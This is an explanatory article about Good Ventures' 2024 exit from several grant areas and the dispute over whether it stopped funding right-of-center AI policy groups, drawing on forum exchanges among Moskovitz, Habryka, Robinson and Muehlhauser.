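# Good Ventures' 2024 withdrawal from right-of-center grantees and Republican outreach

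## Who pays for AI safety policy work, and how a grant is decided

Good Ventures is the private foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has been the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes through misuse or loss of human control. In 2024 the foundation stopped paying for several kinds of work. People close to the field reported that it would no longer support certain groups, including right-leaning policy groups in Washington. Its adviser, then called Open Philanthropy, later confirmed part of this.

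The withdrawal has prompted two claims. The first is that it left AI safety work aimed at conservatives with less money shortly before Republicans took the White House and both houses of Congress. The second is that it strengthened the view that AI safety groups depend on a single Democratic-leaning donor. Judging either claim requires some knowledge of how this work is funded.

### What a policy group does with the money

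The Center for AI Policy opened in Washington in 2023 to persuade Congress to pass AI safety laws. In May 2025 its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, described its work and budget in unusual detail while appealing for donations. Its lobbyists tried to meet most of the congressional staff responsible for AI for half an hour about once a quarter, and they held 406 meetings in under two years. The group ran panels on subjects that staffers already followed, such as AI in education, largely to meet new staffers. It wrote a model bill that would require developers of the most advanced systems to undergo private audits and let a small government office block a release. It also suggested edits to other bills, and three congressional offices accepted them, but none of those bills passed.

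The Center for AI Policy had ten employees and spent about $1.6 million a year, more than 90 percent of it on salaries and health insurance. Congressional staff do not pay for advice, and the center refused money from industry, so it relied on donors. Green-Lowe recalled that in 2024 some wrote six-figure checks after a half-hour video call. In 2025 funding fell by more than half, eight funders, including Open Philanthropy, declined to help, and by June the center had laid off most of its staff. Green-Lowe said that none of the eight offered a specific criticism of the work. Some saw better uses for the money, and some no longer thought politics was a good route to AI safety. The closure is therefore poor evidence about anyone's partisan preferences, but it does show how fast such a group can fold when a few funders change their minds.

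Only a handful of funders pay for this work. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest, estimated that Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025) spent roughly $400 million on AI safety in 2025. The next largest funders were Longview Philanthropy at $60 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund at $35 million and Macroscopic Ventures at $30 million. These figures cover technical research as well as policy, and many are best guesses.

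### The founders and their adviser

Good Ventures was founded in 2011 and has since given more than $5 billion, according to Moskovitz and Tuna's *Our Story*. The tax filings in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* show that it held $7.94 billion in assets in June 2024, with Tuna as president and Moskovitz as secretary and treasurer. Unusually for its size, it employs no full-time staff and relies on the recommendations of Open Philanthropy and of GiveWell, a charity evaluator. In 2023 it paid for $575 million of grants that Open Philanthropy had recommended and only about $4 million in other areas of its own choosing.

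In Stanford PACS's 2026 interview *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna explained that the couple worked with GiveWell to create a separate project, whose research any like-minded donor could use, instead of hiring staff for the foundation. That project began as GiveWell Labs and became independent in 2017 as Open Philanthropy. The organization that advises is therefore separate from the one that pays, but Moskovitz and Tuna are close to both. They sit on Open Philanthropy's board, which Tuna chairs.

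The founders have supervised the work more closely at some times than at others. In Open Philanthropy's early 2024 annual review, Alexander Berger, the chief executive, recalled that at first the approval process for a grant "was an email to Cari". Staff later made many decisions on their own. Berger now reported working more closely with both founders, and said Tuna in particular had "more appetite to engage", so some decisions that staff would recently have made alone would reflect the couple's input. Berger also noted that Open Philanthropy was "not a foundation" and did not ultimately control the couple's money, but expected them to keep deferring to staff to a degree that Berger called appropriate and "very welcome".

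In June 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding work in several areas. Moskovitz, the donor, described the shift in the online discussion under *An update from Good Ventures*: "I deferred for a really long time, until it became too much."

### From first call to payment

Most grants do not start with an application, although Open Philanthropy's AI governance team launched its first open request for proposals in 2024. As Open Philanthropy described its process in early 2025, an investigator, often the program officer for the area, usually began with a one-hour call to find out whether a project might fit. The investigator and the group then spent one to three months working out the activities, the budget and the likely difficulties. An investigator who found the case strong wrote it up for senior leadership, and together they decided, often within two weeks, whether to give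 "conditional approval".

At that point no donor had agreed to pay. The grants team collected the paperwork and sent a formal recommendation to an outside payer, such as the Good Ventures Foundation or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which ran its own legal checks and made its own decision. In 2023 this last stage took a median of 25 days for ordinary US nonprofits, but a grant that involved lobbying could take months. Renewing a grant required a new investigation. A funder can therefore leave a field by letting its current grants run out, without canceling any.

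Of more than 3,500 formal recommendations, over 99.5 percent led to a grant, and most of the exceptions were cancellations that the grantees had requested. That figure covers only proposals that reached the last stage, so it does not show that the donor's approval was a formality. If a donor has said it will not fund some category of work, staff have little reason to spend three months on a proposal in that category. They will drop it early or look for another donor.

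Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, the later version of the same description, still gives a success rate above 99.5 percent, even though Good Ventures had by then stopped funding whole areas. Such a high rate is to be expected if the real refusals happen earlier in the process, where no public statistic captures them. A group that the adviser turns down cannot apply to Good Ventures directly, because Good Ventures does not accept unsolicited requests.

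### Why people said "Open Philanthropy funds it"

For years the distinction between adviser and payer made almost no practical difference. Good Ventures paid for the projects that the adviser's staff liked, so it was harmless to say "Open Philanthropy funds X". Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) acknowledges that for most of its history the organization had worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures", and that outsiders could fairly treat the two as synonymous. One participant in the June 2024 discussion remarked that to grantees the couple, the foundation and the adviser had mostly looked like "an aggregate blob", the place "where the money comes from".

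Using "Open Philanthropy" as shorthand for both the staff and the donor can mislead once the donor rules out categories of grants. Suppose a conservative think tank asked Open Philanthropy for support and got nothing from Good Ventures. In 2022, the natural inference was that the staff had found the proposal weak. After 2024, it was also possible that the staff had found it strong but knew Good Ventures would not pay for it. The statement "Open Philanthropy supports right-leaning work" may also be true even if Good Ventures pays for none of that work, because the staff can take a proposal elsewhere.

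In a post from the GiveWell Labs years, Open Philanthropy gave Good Ventures the final say on any grant, and added that if the two disagreed about an important one, "we may approach other donors". For a long time there were few such donors. By 2024 they supplied about 15 percent of the money that Open Philanthropy raised or directed, and Berger wrote that it had become "increasingly incorrect" to think of the organization as a single funder. But each partner had its own preferences and limits, so money that one had set aside for lead poisoning could not replace money that Good Ventures withheld from a think tank.

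Open Philanthropy's public grants database generally left out money from donors other than Good Ventures. A group's absence from the database is therefore some evidence that Good Ventures did not fund it, but almost no evidence of what Open Philanthropy's staff thought of the group or whether they found it money from another donor.

### What the tax code allows

Tax law also limits who can pay for what, regardless of party. US nonprofits that work on policy mostly fall into two categories, named after sections of the tax code. A 501(c)(3) charity may do only a limited amount of lobbying and may not engage in campaigns at all, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal* (2024). A 501(c)(4) "social welfare" organization may lobby without limit, and the IRS allows it to do some campaign work as long as campaigning is not its primary activity. Donors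 cannot deduct gifts to a 501(c)(4) as charitable contributions. The Center for AI Policy was a 501(c)(4), so it could press for particular bills and endorse candidates.

A private foundation such as Good Ventures faces tighter rules than the charities it supports. According to the IRS's *Private foundation taxable expenditures*, it owes a tax on money it spends to influence legislation or a particular election. It also owes the tax on grants to most organizations other than public charities, unless it follows a set of procedures for supervising the grant, known as "expenditure responsibility".

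These rules still let foundations support groups that lobby. The IRS's *General support grants to public charities* explains that a foundation may give unrestricted money to a charity that lobbies, provided it does not earmark the grant for lobbying. The charity may later spend the money on its permitted lobbying without consequences for the foundation. A foundation can also back a specific project that includes some lobbying. Adler & Colvin's *Lobbying Overview for Private Foundations* says the grant must be smaller than the project's non-lobbying budget. If a charity plans a $1 million project that includes $200,000 of lobbying, a foundation could safely contribute $700,000. Grants to a 501(c)(4) are harder because the foundation has to follow the supervision procedures and the grant agreement must expressly forbid using the money for lobbying.

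So the Good Ventures Foundation could not simply have paid the Center for AI Policy to lobby Congress, though other funders could have. Years earlier, Open Philanthropy had recommended $2 million for the Alliance for Safety and Justice Action Fund, a criminal justice group, partly for lobbying, and a separate 501(c)(4) made that grant. Many policy groups keep both a 501(c)(3) and a 501(c)(4) for the same reason. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which works on AI policy, has both. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* quotes a passage saying that "Open Phil" made large grants to each, but that shorthand doesn't show which kind of entity paid.

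The ban on election spending also means that Moskovitz's donations to Democratic campaigns have to come from outside the foundation.

The tax rules matter to the events of 2024 mainly as an alternative explanation. A conservative 501(c)(4)'s tax status might be enough to explain its absence from Good Ventures' grantees. But the rules treat left and right alike, so they cannot explain why a foundation would reject a conservative 501(c)(3) while funding a nonpartisan one for similar work.

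### Right-of-center groups and Republican outreach

"Funding the right" can mean funding right-of-center groups or funding Republican outreach. A right-of-center group is a policy organization that identifies with the conservative, libertarian or Republican side, or draws most of its staff from there. One example is the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington technology think tank formerly called the Lincoln Network. Republican outreach is work to inform or persuade Republican officials and conservative audiences, and anyone can do it, whatever their politics.

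The Center for AI Policy, which called itself nonpartisan, did a good deal of outreach. Its government relations team included a former legislative director for John Mica, a Republican congressman from Florida, and a former adviser to Anna Eshoo, a Democrat from California. Its communications director had advised John McCain's 2008 presidential campaign. In April 2025 the group rewrote its model bill into what Green-Lowe called a "more Republican-friendly scheme", which gave more work to private auditors and less to a federal bureaucracy. It also endorsed Tom Kean Jr., a Republican congressman from New Jersey who had pledged to promote AI safety.

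A donor can be willing to fund Republican outreach but not right-of-center groups. Unrestricted support for a conservative think tank helps sustain all its work, which may include work on immigration or taxes that the donor dislikes. This is much less of a problem with a grant to a nonpartisan AI group that regularly meets with Republican offices. A report that Good Ventures had turned down a right-of-center group would therefore leave open whether it also objected to Republican outreach, and a grant for outreach would not show that right-of-center groups were welcome to apply.

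## The June 2024 announcement and the reasons given for it

Good Ventures announced its withdrawal in a three-paragraph statement, *An update from Good Ventures*. The foundation said it generally planned to keep increasing its grants in its existing focus areas but would "exit a handful of sub-causes". It said these made up less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking and less than 10 percent of any one focus area, and that it was not closing any whole program. By default, it would also stop expanding into new causes in the near term. It had already told the immediately affected grantees, and it assured them that the decision did not reflect the value of their work.

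Good Ventures attributed the decision to its leaders' limited attention. It had grown quickly, aiming for a rate of giving that would eventually spend the founders' fortune, and each new cause or sub-cause had taken more of its leaders' time than planned. It now wanted fewer strategies, on which its leaders would "feel more bought in". The foundation took responsibility for the choice and said that Open Philanthropy's staff had not made it. It acknowledged that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities and hoped that other donors would take some of them.

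Good Ventures could probably have dropped several AI policy groups the size of the Center for AI Policy without exceeding either limit, since 5 percent of its 2023 giving was close to $29 million. The percentages also cover only grants it was already making, so a think tank that had never received one would not count toward the 5 percent, even if Good Ventures had privately ruled it out.

Berger (2024) posted the statement under the same title on June 14 on the Effective Altruism Forum, the main discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Berger apologized to the affected grantees for the surprise and for Open Philanthropy's part in failing to anticipate it. Berger said Open Philanthropy would now set a higher bar for recommendations that might use up Good Ventures' limited "bandwidth". Berger called relying so heavily on one funder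 a "structural risk", especially in work on global catastrophes, and invited other philanthropists to get in touch.

Neither the statement nor Berger's post mentions right-of-center groups, conservatives or Republicans. Open Philanthropy used the phrase "right-of-center AI policy" in a comment it added beneath the post in October 2025, when Good Ventures became more open to such work.

Open Philanthropy also did not discuss the exits in its review of the year, *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025*. It described the search for other donors as a long-held ambition, which it could pursue now that Good Ventures was nearing its target rate of spending. Berger had been franker in his June post, writing that Open Philanthropy had always meant to move in that direction but that the Good Ventures decision had "accelerated our timeline".

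### Which areas lost their funding

Neither organization published a list of what Good Ventures had dropped, as *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* (2024) noted on the same forum a few months later. In the June discussion, one commenter listed wild animal welfare, all invertebrate welfare (including farmed shrimp), digital minds and gene editing as dropped areas, but gave no source.

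The best-documented exit is from wild animal welfare. In *Wild Animal Initiative has urgent need for more funding*, Wild Animal Initiative, a charity that funds research in the field, named it as one of the areas Good Ventures was phasing out. In a later post, *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape*, the charity said that Good Ventures "would no longer allow Open Philanthropy to fund" such work. The charity's existing grant, worth $2 million a year and about half its budget, would run until the end of June 2026. The Navigation Fund, a new foundation, planned to give about $1 million for the rest of that year. Even so, the charity thought it would probably have to cut its grants to academic researchers by 50 to 80 percent.

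Several grantees described Good Ventures' exit from invertebrate welfare in reply to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* Rethink Priorities, a research organization, reported that Good Ventures had left farmed invertebrates and wild animals, two areas in which it had supported much of the group's recent work. The Shrimp Welfare Project had received 80 to 90 percent of its funding from Open Philanthropy, and the Navigation Fund planned to replace that money through 2026. The Arthropoda Foundation, which supports scientists who study insect sentience and welfare, had not yet replaced all the money it lost.

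In Open Philanthropy's June post, Berger named digital minds, the question of whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally, as a potential new area that Good Ventures did not plan to fund. Good Ventures was therefore declining to enter a field more than leaving one. Rethink Priorities thought it had also lost significant funding for digital sentience, but called that estimate speculative.

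Parts of the rationalist community also lost support. Rationalists are a loose network of people, centered on the San Francisco Bay Area and the website LessWrong, who try to reason more accurately and took an early interest in the risks of AI. Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, which operates LessWrong and a conference venue called Lighthaven. He had concluded, from an email and from what others were saying, that Open Philanthropy could no longer make grants to Lightcone. Moskovitz's replies to him support that conclusion. Nobody in the discussion confirmed the exit from gene editing.

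These accounts are not a complete list. Someone replying in the June discussion said that some of the exits were "on the AI side" but did not name them. Leaf, which works with high-school students, later reported that Open Philanthropy had stopped funding community-building aimed at minors. That was not on the June list either, though it may have been a separate decision.

Some grantees also had reasons to keep quiet. Wild Animal Initiative understood that the Navigation Fund had not named the charities it was rescuing because at least one of them feared for its reputation. A conservative think tank might have been equally reluctant to disclose that a prominent Democratic donor had turned it away, so the lack of any such account from June 2024 is only weak evidence against the later reports.

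### Moskovitz's reasons

Moskovitz answered questions at length under Berger's post and gave a fuller explanation than the official statement did. He later deleted his account, and the forum now labels his comments "anonymous". A copy of his profile, saved while it still carried his name, shows that he wrote many of them, including remarks about paying for platforms and about national politics. The comments about Chesa Boudin and "broad strokes" are not on that copy, but the context leaves little doubt that they are also his. The writer speaks in the first person as the donor behind the grants, and others in the discussion treat the writer as Moskovitz.

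The shortage of time and energy came partly from a lack of conviction. Moskovitz reported spending some energy on nearly every cause area and finding this harder when an area seemed less compelling. For example, after long thought, Moskovitz remained unconvinced that insect welfare deserved money that could help chickens, cows or pigs, and preferred to let someone who felt strongly about it "take the wheel". The sums were small, but the number of such areas kept growing.

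Some participants did not believe this. One asked why digital minds should take up more of the foundation's attention than technical AI safety research. Habryka suspected that "limited capacity" was a euphemism. He guessed that Moskovitz and Tuna did not think the abandoned areas were valuable, and that they were especially wary of work that might hurt their reputation or was "weird" in ways that might have other downsides for them.

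Moskovitz rejected the first part of that guess, saying that all the areas were probably valuable "in expectation". At first Moskovitz agreed with the second part, and added that the costs also fell on the wider movement. For example, research on digital minds could lead people to think that AI safety was about machines becoming conscious, as in the *Terminator* films. When readers took this answer to mean that the exits were only about public relations, Moskovitz withdrew it and called "PR risk" too narrow a frame. "Energy, attention, stress, political influence" were also at stake, and Moskovitz considered them "more finite than capital".

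So reputation did matter, but it was one of several downsides. Moskovitz came closest to stating a general rule in a reply to Habryka, where he explained that Good Ventures had pulled back from areas that combined "low conviction" with the "highest pain potential". Good Ventures could keep funding a painful area if its founders believed in it strongly enough.

Moskovitz also felt responsible for what grantees did. In an earlier discussion about giving the community more say over grants, Moskovitz had already admitted to disliking this responsibility, even when mostly deferring to Berger, because deferring was itself a decision. In *Works in Progress*, an essay from early 2024, Moskovitz argued that a person who wants to do the most good is still bound by duties, such as obeying the law, that should not be reconsidered case by case. A donor with that outlook would not decide whether to make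 a grant by its expected benefits alone.

One participant suggested that Good Ventures give a large endowment to an independent grantmaker, so that it could truthfully tell critics it did not control the grants. Moskovitz had once proposed the same thing, but the team had replied that it was naive to expect critics to accept this, and he had come to agree. The public would hold the founders responsible for every grant that followed from their decisions, even if someone else chose it.

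Moskovitz's example was Chesa Boudin, who became San Francisco's district attorney in 2020. *Fear & Loathing in San Francisco* (Cook, 2022) recounts that Boudin tried to end cash bail, send more nonviolent offenders to programs outside prison and prosecute abusive police officers. Opponents blamed him for the city's crime, and voters recalled him in 2022 (KQED). Moskovitz wrote that many people in the city reviled the couple for supporting Boudin, although he had neither voted for Boudin nor taken part in the recall vote. The only connection was a 2019 grant, for unrelated work, to a group that later backed Boudin. A public clarification had helped only a little.

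The trouble in this example came from a grantee's support for a politician on the left, so it does not suggest a special aversion to conservatives. The same reasoning would still count against many right-of-center groups, since people might hold the couple responsible for a think tank's work on subjects other than AI. Moskovitz did not draw that conclusion in the thread, but it follows easily from the example.

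Having another large donor to many of the same causes had not helped Moskovitz either. That donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, had founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in 2022. Moskovitz complained that outsiders saw him as just another follower of Bankman-Fried's worldview.

Moskovitz's strongest words were about personal disgust more than public criticism. Moskovitz wrote, "I do want agency over our grants," and described waking up to find "somebody I personally loathe getting platformed" with the couple's own money, but did not name the person. In another comment, Moskovitz blamed rationalists for making room for fringe opinions through "decoupling", or judging a person's argument on one subject separately from that person's views on others. One participant wondered whether this referred to Manifest, a conference at Lighthaven that had drawn criticism for hosting speakers with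 racist views. If so, that would explain an objection to Lightcone, but one could infer little from it about Moskovitz's attitude to an ordinary Republican policy group.

Moskovitz deliberately held back details. He said that more information gave critics more "attack surface", so the donor would "choose to be less legible instead". He later clarified that the attacks came from effective altruists, who wanted to argue over where each boundary lay. This helps explain why Good Ventures published no list. It also makes the silence about right-of-center groups hard to interpret, since Good Ventures had also stopped funding work on wild animals and shrimp without naming either.

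### "Our national political work"

Moskovitz did mention politics in one comment, citing "anxiety about potential retribution from our national political work" as an example of a cost other than money. Moskovitz described this work as "a stressful side hustle we have this year" that was arguably not part of effective altruism, and had hoped it would not recur. The comment came five months before the 2024 presidential election, and the couple were longtime donors to Democrats.

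In context, this is closer to the opposite of a confession that partisanship lay behind the exits, though a reader who already suspects that could easily take it as one. Moskovitz offered it as a burden he accepts "where I have conviction" and contrasted it with insect welfare, where conviction was lacking. Good Ventures was leaving insect welfare, but under the rule about low conviction and high pain, the founders chose to keep the political work despite the anxiety.

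There may still be an indirect link. If the election was using up energy that Moskovitz considered finite, less remained for grants that needed defending. Moskovitz also considered political influence scarce, and a donor trying to preserve influence among Democrats might avoid conservative grantees. But fear of Republican retribution could equally lead a donor to want a few conservative grantees to point to. Moskovitz made neither argument, and the remark isn't evidence for one over the other.

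### A blacklist or an exit

Habryka mainly objected that Good Ventures had misdescribed what it was doing. When a foundation exits a cause, it stops funding everyone who works on it. But Open Philanthropy could apparently no longer support Lightcone, even though Lightcone worked on AI safety, which Good Ventures still funded. Habryka concluded that this was "more of a blacklist", which excluded people for their methods, associations or conclusions even though they shared the funder's aims.

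Habryka thought this especially dangerous in AI safety, where nobody knew which ideas would matter. He thought researchers should be free to reach unpopular conclusions, and funders should judge them on their consistency, predictions and results. He also argued that the "weird" work had attracted other major donors to the field, including Jaan Tallinn, the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so dropping it might drive money away. Moskovitz found that counterintuitive and believed the movement had been losing its appeal to other funders. Neither offered much evidence for his view.

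Habryka asked Moskovitz to let Open Philanthropy judge whether Lightcone's work reduced the risks of AI, or to evaluate it personally if there was time. Moskovitz replied that time was "precisely the problem". The foundation had first tried to remove troublesome grants with "a scalpel", but Moskovitz's impressions of grants when they were made had not predicted their outcomes well enough. Moskovitz also did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgment enough. Moskovitz said "broad strokes were pragmatically needed", and preferred losing some value to remaining responsible for the rationalist community, even if funding it would do good on balance.

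In that reply, Moskovitz conceded most of Habryka's factual claim. He defended the use of a broad category and did not argue that Lightcone's work fell outside AI safety or lacked merit. Habryka had lost funding and was not a neutral witness, but Moskovitz's own words support his description. Habryka accepted Moskovitz's summary as reasonable but added that it was important to be clear about exactly what the broad strokes covered, which Moskovitz never specified.

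The case for excluding whole categories of grantees is stronger than Habryka allowed. A foundation with no full-time staff cannot examine every grantee's associates, and a simple rule spares its founders a new argument each time. But such a rule also shuts out good groups that happen to be in an excluded category, and it constrains an adviser whose staff may rate those groups highly. Habryka predicted that Open Philanthropy's staff would no longer be able to make a "non-trivial chunk" of their most valuable grants. Berger agreed with "non-trivial" but considered it a matter of judgment whether the shift was "huge".

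Berger said that Open Philanthropy could still support the abandoned areas if it found another donor to fund them. But an anonymous participant had heard second-hand that managers had told staff to stop the work altogether, and that some of Open Philanthropy's leaders wanted it to end. Moskovitz agreed with Berger's account.

The exchange about Lightcone shows that Good Ventures could keep funding AI safety while refusing a whole class of groups within it. It could have excluded right-of-center policy groups in the same way without contradicting its June statement, and Habryka claimed later in 2024 that it had excluded them.

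## What Good Ventures would not fund: the dispute of autumn 2024

In the run-up to the November 2024 presidential election, Habryka wrote on LessWrong that Open Philanthropy did not want to fund anything "even slightly right of center in any policy work". He had pieced this together from things he had heard, and he warned at the start that he was speculating about an organization he believed was managing its image somewhat deceptively. He was "quite confident of the broad trends" but thought he was more likely to be wrong here than on subjects where the evidence was easier to interpret.

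Habryka also proposed a motive, writing that Moskovitz was very active in the Democratic Party and did not want any affiliation with things that were "right-coded", meaning associated with the right. The claim about what Moskovitz wanted is a guess, but he was clearly active in the party. He had been one of the largest donors behind Joe Biden's victory in 2020, and Biden met with him at a San Francisco hotel in February 2024.

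The remark about policy was one item in a long list of people and groups that Habryka believed could no longer get money through Open Philanthropy. He marked some entries as uncertain and added exceptions within hours. He did not name any conservative group that Open Philanthropy had turned away. When a reader asked for examples, he said he knew of no public ones and was uncomfortable sharing what he had heard in private.

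Habryka narrowed his claim when questioned. One reader brought up the Horizon Fellowship, a nonpartisan program that places fellows in both Democratic and Republican congressional offices and had Open Philanthropy's support. Habryka agreed that explicitly bipartisan work could still get money. He added that many of Open Philanthropy's staff would love to support more groups on the right, but that Moskovitz's constraints mostly prevented it. This claim is quite different from his original one because it is about right-of-center organizations and puts the responsibility on the donor instead of the adviser.

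Another commenter, who claimed a "pretty different lens" from Habryka's, agreed that it was bad for Open Philanthropy to refuse right-coded work, but did not describe a refusal either. Habryka said several Open Philanthropy employees had confirmed his description of the June exits as a blacklist, under which a group working in one of the abandoned areas could lose support for all its other work. That does not establish whether conservative policy was one of those areas.

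### "This is false"

Someone involved in the Manifest conference reposted a comment by Habryka under *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* By November 6, the day after the election, a commenter named Zach had replied, "This is false."

The same three words appear among the comments on Zachary Robinson's forum profile, so Zach is Robinson. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Zachary Robinson*, he became the centre's chief executive in February 2024. The centre runs conferences and other programs for the effective altruism movement. Robinson was previously Open Philanthropy's chief of staff and managed its communications and grantmaking teams.

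Robinson was therefore well placed to know how Open Philanthropy had worked, but he no longer spoke for it. Because of when he left, he may not have seen the change in Moskovitz's attitude, which Habryka later dated to somewhere between mid-2023 and early 2024. Robinson may have kept in touch with former colleagues, but he did not say how he knew, or whether he was rejecting the whole claim or only the words "even slightly". He had once briefly managed Open Philanthropy's criminal justice program, which in 2021 supported a project at the American Conservative Union. If he had grants like that in mind, he and Habryka were partly talking about different years.

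Habryka, annoyed, complained that someone "high up" had contradicted him on authority alone after he had explained his reasons at length. He had talked to several people at or close to Open Philanthropy who seemed to agree that it was "very hesitant to fund anything right-coded", and he said Moskovitz had made fairly concrete statements to the same effect. He then wrote out the reply he would have accepted: Open Philanthropy had become "much more hesitant to fund right-leaning political organizations", but this was a strong tendency that a good enough project could often overcome, and Habryka had been wrong to describe it as a hard line.

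He was fairly sure that Robinson believed something like this. Either way, the suggested reply was a large concession, because "hesitant" is much weaker than the claim Robinson had denied.

Someone else had offered Civita, a Norwegian think tank, as a counterexample. Open Philanthropy had supported it to build conservative backing for foreign aid. Habryka dismissed the example, saying he had meant American politics, where the polarization was. That was reasonable, although his original sentence wasn't limited to American politics.

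### What Muehlhauser confirmed

Luke Muehlhauser led Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance and policy. Later in November, when it was clear that Republicans would control the White House and Congress, he posted a list of what he considered misconceptions about its grants, with corrections. He wrote that most of the guesses he had seen about why it had declined to fund someone were wrong. He also wrote that, besides Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy advised more than twenty philanthropists interested in catastrophic risks. Over the previous year it had helped move tens of millions of dollars from such donors to groups in the field, including some that Good Ventures had recently exited.

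Muehlhauser wrote that reducing the risks of AI was not an inherently liberal or conservative goal. But most people in AI policy and their networks leaned left, he wrote, which made work with conservative audiences "especially urgent and neglected". His team regularly recommended right-of-center opportunities to "several funders".

He did not say whether Good Ventures was one of them. A reader named Jason asked whether the omission meant anything. Jason reasoned that if Open Philanthropy could recommend such work to Good Ventures, it would be surprising for such a well-written post not to mention it.

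Muehlhauser described the exclusion only at this point. Good Ventures had indicated "some time ago" that it did not think it was the right funder for "some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy". He added that the boundaries were somewhat fuzzy, were "pretty far from" the aversion Habryka had described, and might shift in the future. Open Philanthropy also regularly recommended right-of-center policy work to other donors. Muehlhauser did not think any of this should affect people's plans much, because he believed good projects were scarcer than money. Another reader asked which kinds of advocacy he meant and got no answer in the thread.

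Habryka replied that most readers of the original post would have concluded that Good Ventures had no substantial objection to right-of-center grants. That seems fair. Muehlhauser had called Good Ventures "among the most open and flexible" of the AI funders he advised, and a few paragraphs later he said that several funders received right-of-center recommendations. A reader would naturally have assumed that Good Ventures was one of them. Muehlhauser did write that Good Ventures, like every other donor, had its own preferences and restrictions, but he didn't mention that one of them concerned the right-of-center work he was calling urgent.

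Muehlhauser's answer also leaves the timing uncertain, since "some time ago" could mean June 2024, when Good Ventures announced its exits, or well before. His answer shows that by November 2024 Good Ventures had decided not to fund certain groups, but not that it had previously supported such groups, because a foundation can say that it is not the right funder for something it has never funded.

### How much of the claim holds up

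People in these threads argued about at least three different claims as though they were one. The claims have quite different implications for a conservative group seeking funding.

The broadest claim is that nothing right of center could get a grant in any area of policy. Its main source is Habryka's first comment, in which he was reporting what he had heard. Robinson denied it, Muehlhauser called the truth "pretty far from" it, and Habryka soon retreated from it. One commenter under *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* pointed to older grants for the Niskanen Center's immigration work and for the American Conservative Union's criminal justice project. Those grants show that there was no such rule in earlier years. They are weak evidence about 2024, and Habryka's quick, AI-assisted search of that year's grants found no clear counterexample. The claim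 is wrong about Open Philanthropy, though, because its staff were recommending right-of-center work to other donors.

A narrower claim is that Good Ventures would not fund any right-of-center group working on AI policy. Habryka had mostly moved to this position by the time he discussed Horizon, and Muehlhauser's replies give it some indirect support. To show that Good Ventures did fund work that reached the right, Muehlhauser cited Horizon's fellows and other grantees who regularly met with Republicans. He did not name a right-of-center AI group with a Good Ventures grant, which would have been a better example. This omission is suggestive, but he was writing quickly and had said he would not have much time for comments.

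But his own phrase, "some kinds," suggests that Good Ventures had not ruled out every such group. Berger used similar wording in October 2025, when he announced that Good Ventures was open to "a wider range" of right-of-center AI policy recommendations. That implies it was already open to a narrower range, although an executive announcing good news might say "wider" even if the earlier range had been close to zero.

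The claim with by far the best evidence is the one Muehlhauser made himself, that Good Ventures did not want to fund some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy. He was responsible for the relevant recommendations and was reporting what the donor had told his organization. He also had no obvious reason to invent a restriction that made his largest funder look partisan.

The claim is modest partly because it is vague. "Advocacy" might mean lobbying for bills, or most of what a Washington think tank does. If it meant only lobbying, the tax rules would explain some of the caution, but not why it applied only to the right.

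### Party, reputation, morals or attention

Muehlhauser gave no reason for the exclusion. Habryka discussed the motive again in *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (Van Nostrand and Telleen-Lawton, 2025), a podcast episode released on April 28, 2025. By then he put more weight on reputation in general than on the Democratic Party. He said that Moskovitz had become more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this had severely restricted what Open Philanthropy could fund. According to Habryka, a project had to be good and also obviously low-risk for the donor's reputation, because staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

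The hosts warned that the episode was "pretty one sided", which they and Habryka regretted. They had invited Open Philanthropy to record its own episode. It declined but sent a written response, which they linked to and read out at the end.

If Habryka was right about the lack of contact, Good Ventures would hardly have needed a rule against conservative groups, because staff who could not quickly show that a think tank was harmless would have dropped it themselves. This would help explain why the boundary was so fuzzy, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Muehlhauser said that Good Ventures had raised the matter with Open Philanthropy directly. His account also counts against a theory from the LessWrong thread that Open Philanthropy had become more cautious because Holden Karnofsky, its co-founder and former chief executive, had stepped away.

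Good Ventures was paying for fellows in Republican offices, which a donor who only wanted to help Democrats would have little reason to do, so simple party loyalty is a poor explanation. Habryka predicted that Horizon's funding would be in danger if the program became publicly associated with the right, but not if it became associated with the left. That asymmetry would be good evidence of partisanship, but nobody had yet tested the prediction.

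Another possibility is that Moskovitz feared conservative grantees would reduce his influence among Democrats. One commenter under *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* tentatively favored this explanation. The commenter did not mind a donor refusing to fund ideas he thought were bad, but found it "a lot dodgier" to refuse them because they looked bad to powerful Democrats. This theory fits the pattern better than simple loyalty does, since a bipartisan fellowship would not embarrass a Democratic donor and conservative advocacy might. But Moskovitz never said that conservative grantees threatened his influence.

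Some people thought such a motive would be sensible. One AI safety researcher on LessWrong would have traded all of Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding for the power to choose the winner of every presidential election, and thought a smaller trade of the same kind was probably worth making too. Habryka replied that secretly avoiding one of the two major parties did additional damage by giving everyone a false picture of the field. A commenter under *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* defended focusing on Democrats before the election, arguing that AI safety advocates had no hope of influencing Trump. The researcher and the commenter both assumed that the funder had such a strategy, so their comments are not evidence that it did.

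People also disagreed about whether "reputation" was the right word for Moskovitz's concerns. Another commenter under *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* collected passages in which Moskovitz had called that description too narrow, including one where he said he could not escape responsibility for grantees "reputationally or otherwise". Habryka thought that Moskovitz had complained about particular misreadings while confirming the broad picture, and that Moskovitz was uncomfortable owning the implications of what he had said. A third person suggested that Moskovitz cared less about a good reputation than about its benefits, such as fewer demands on his time and more political influence.

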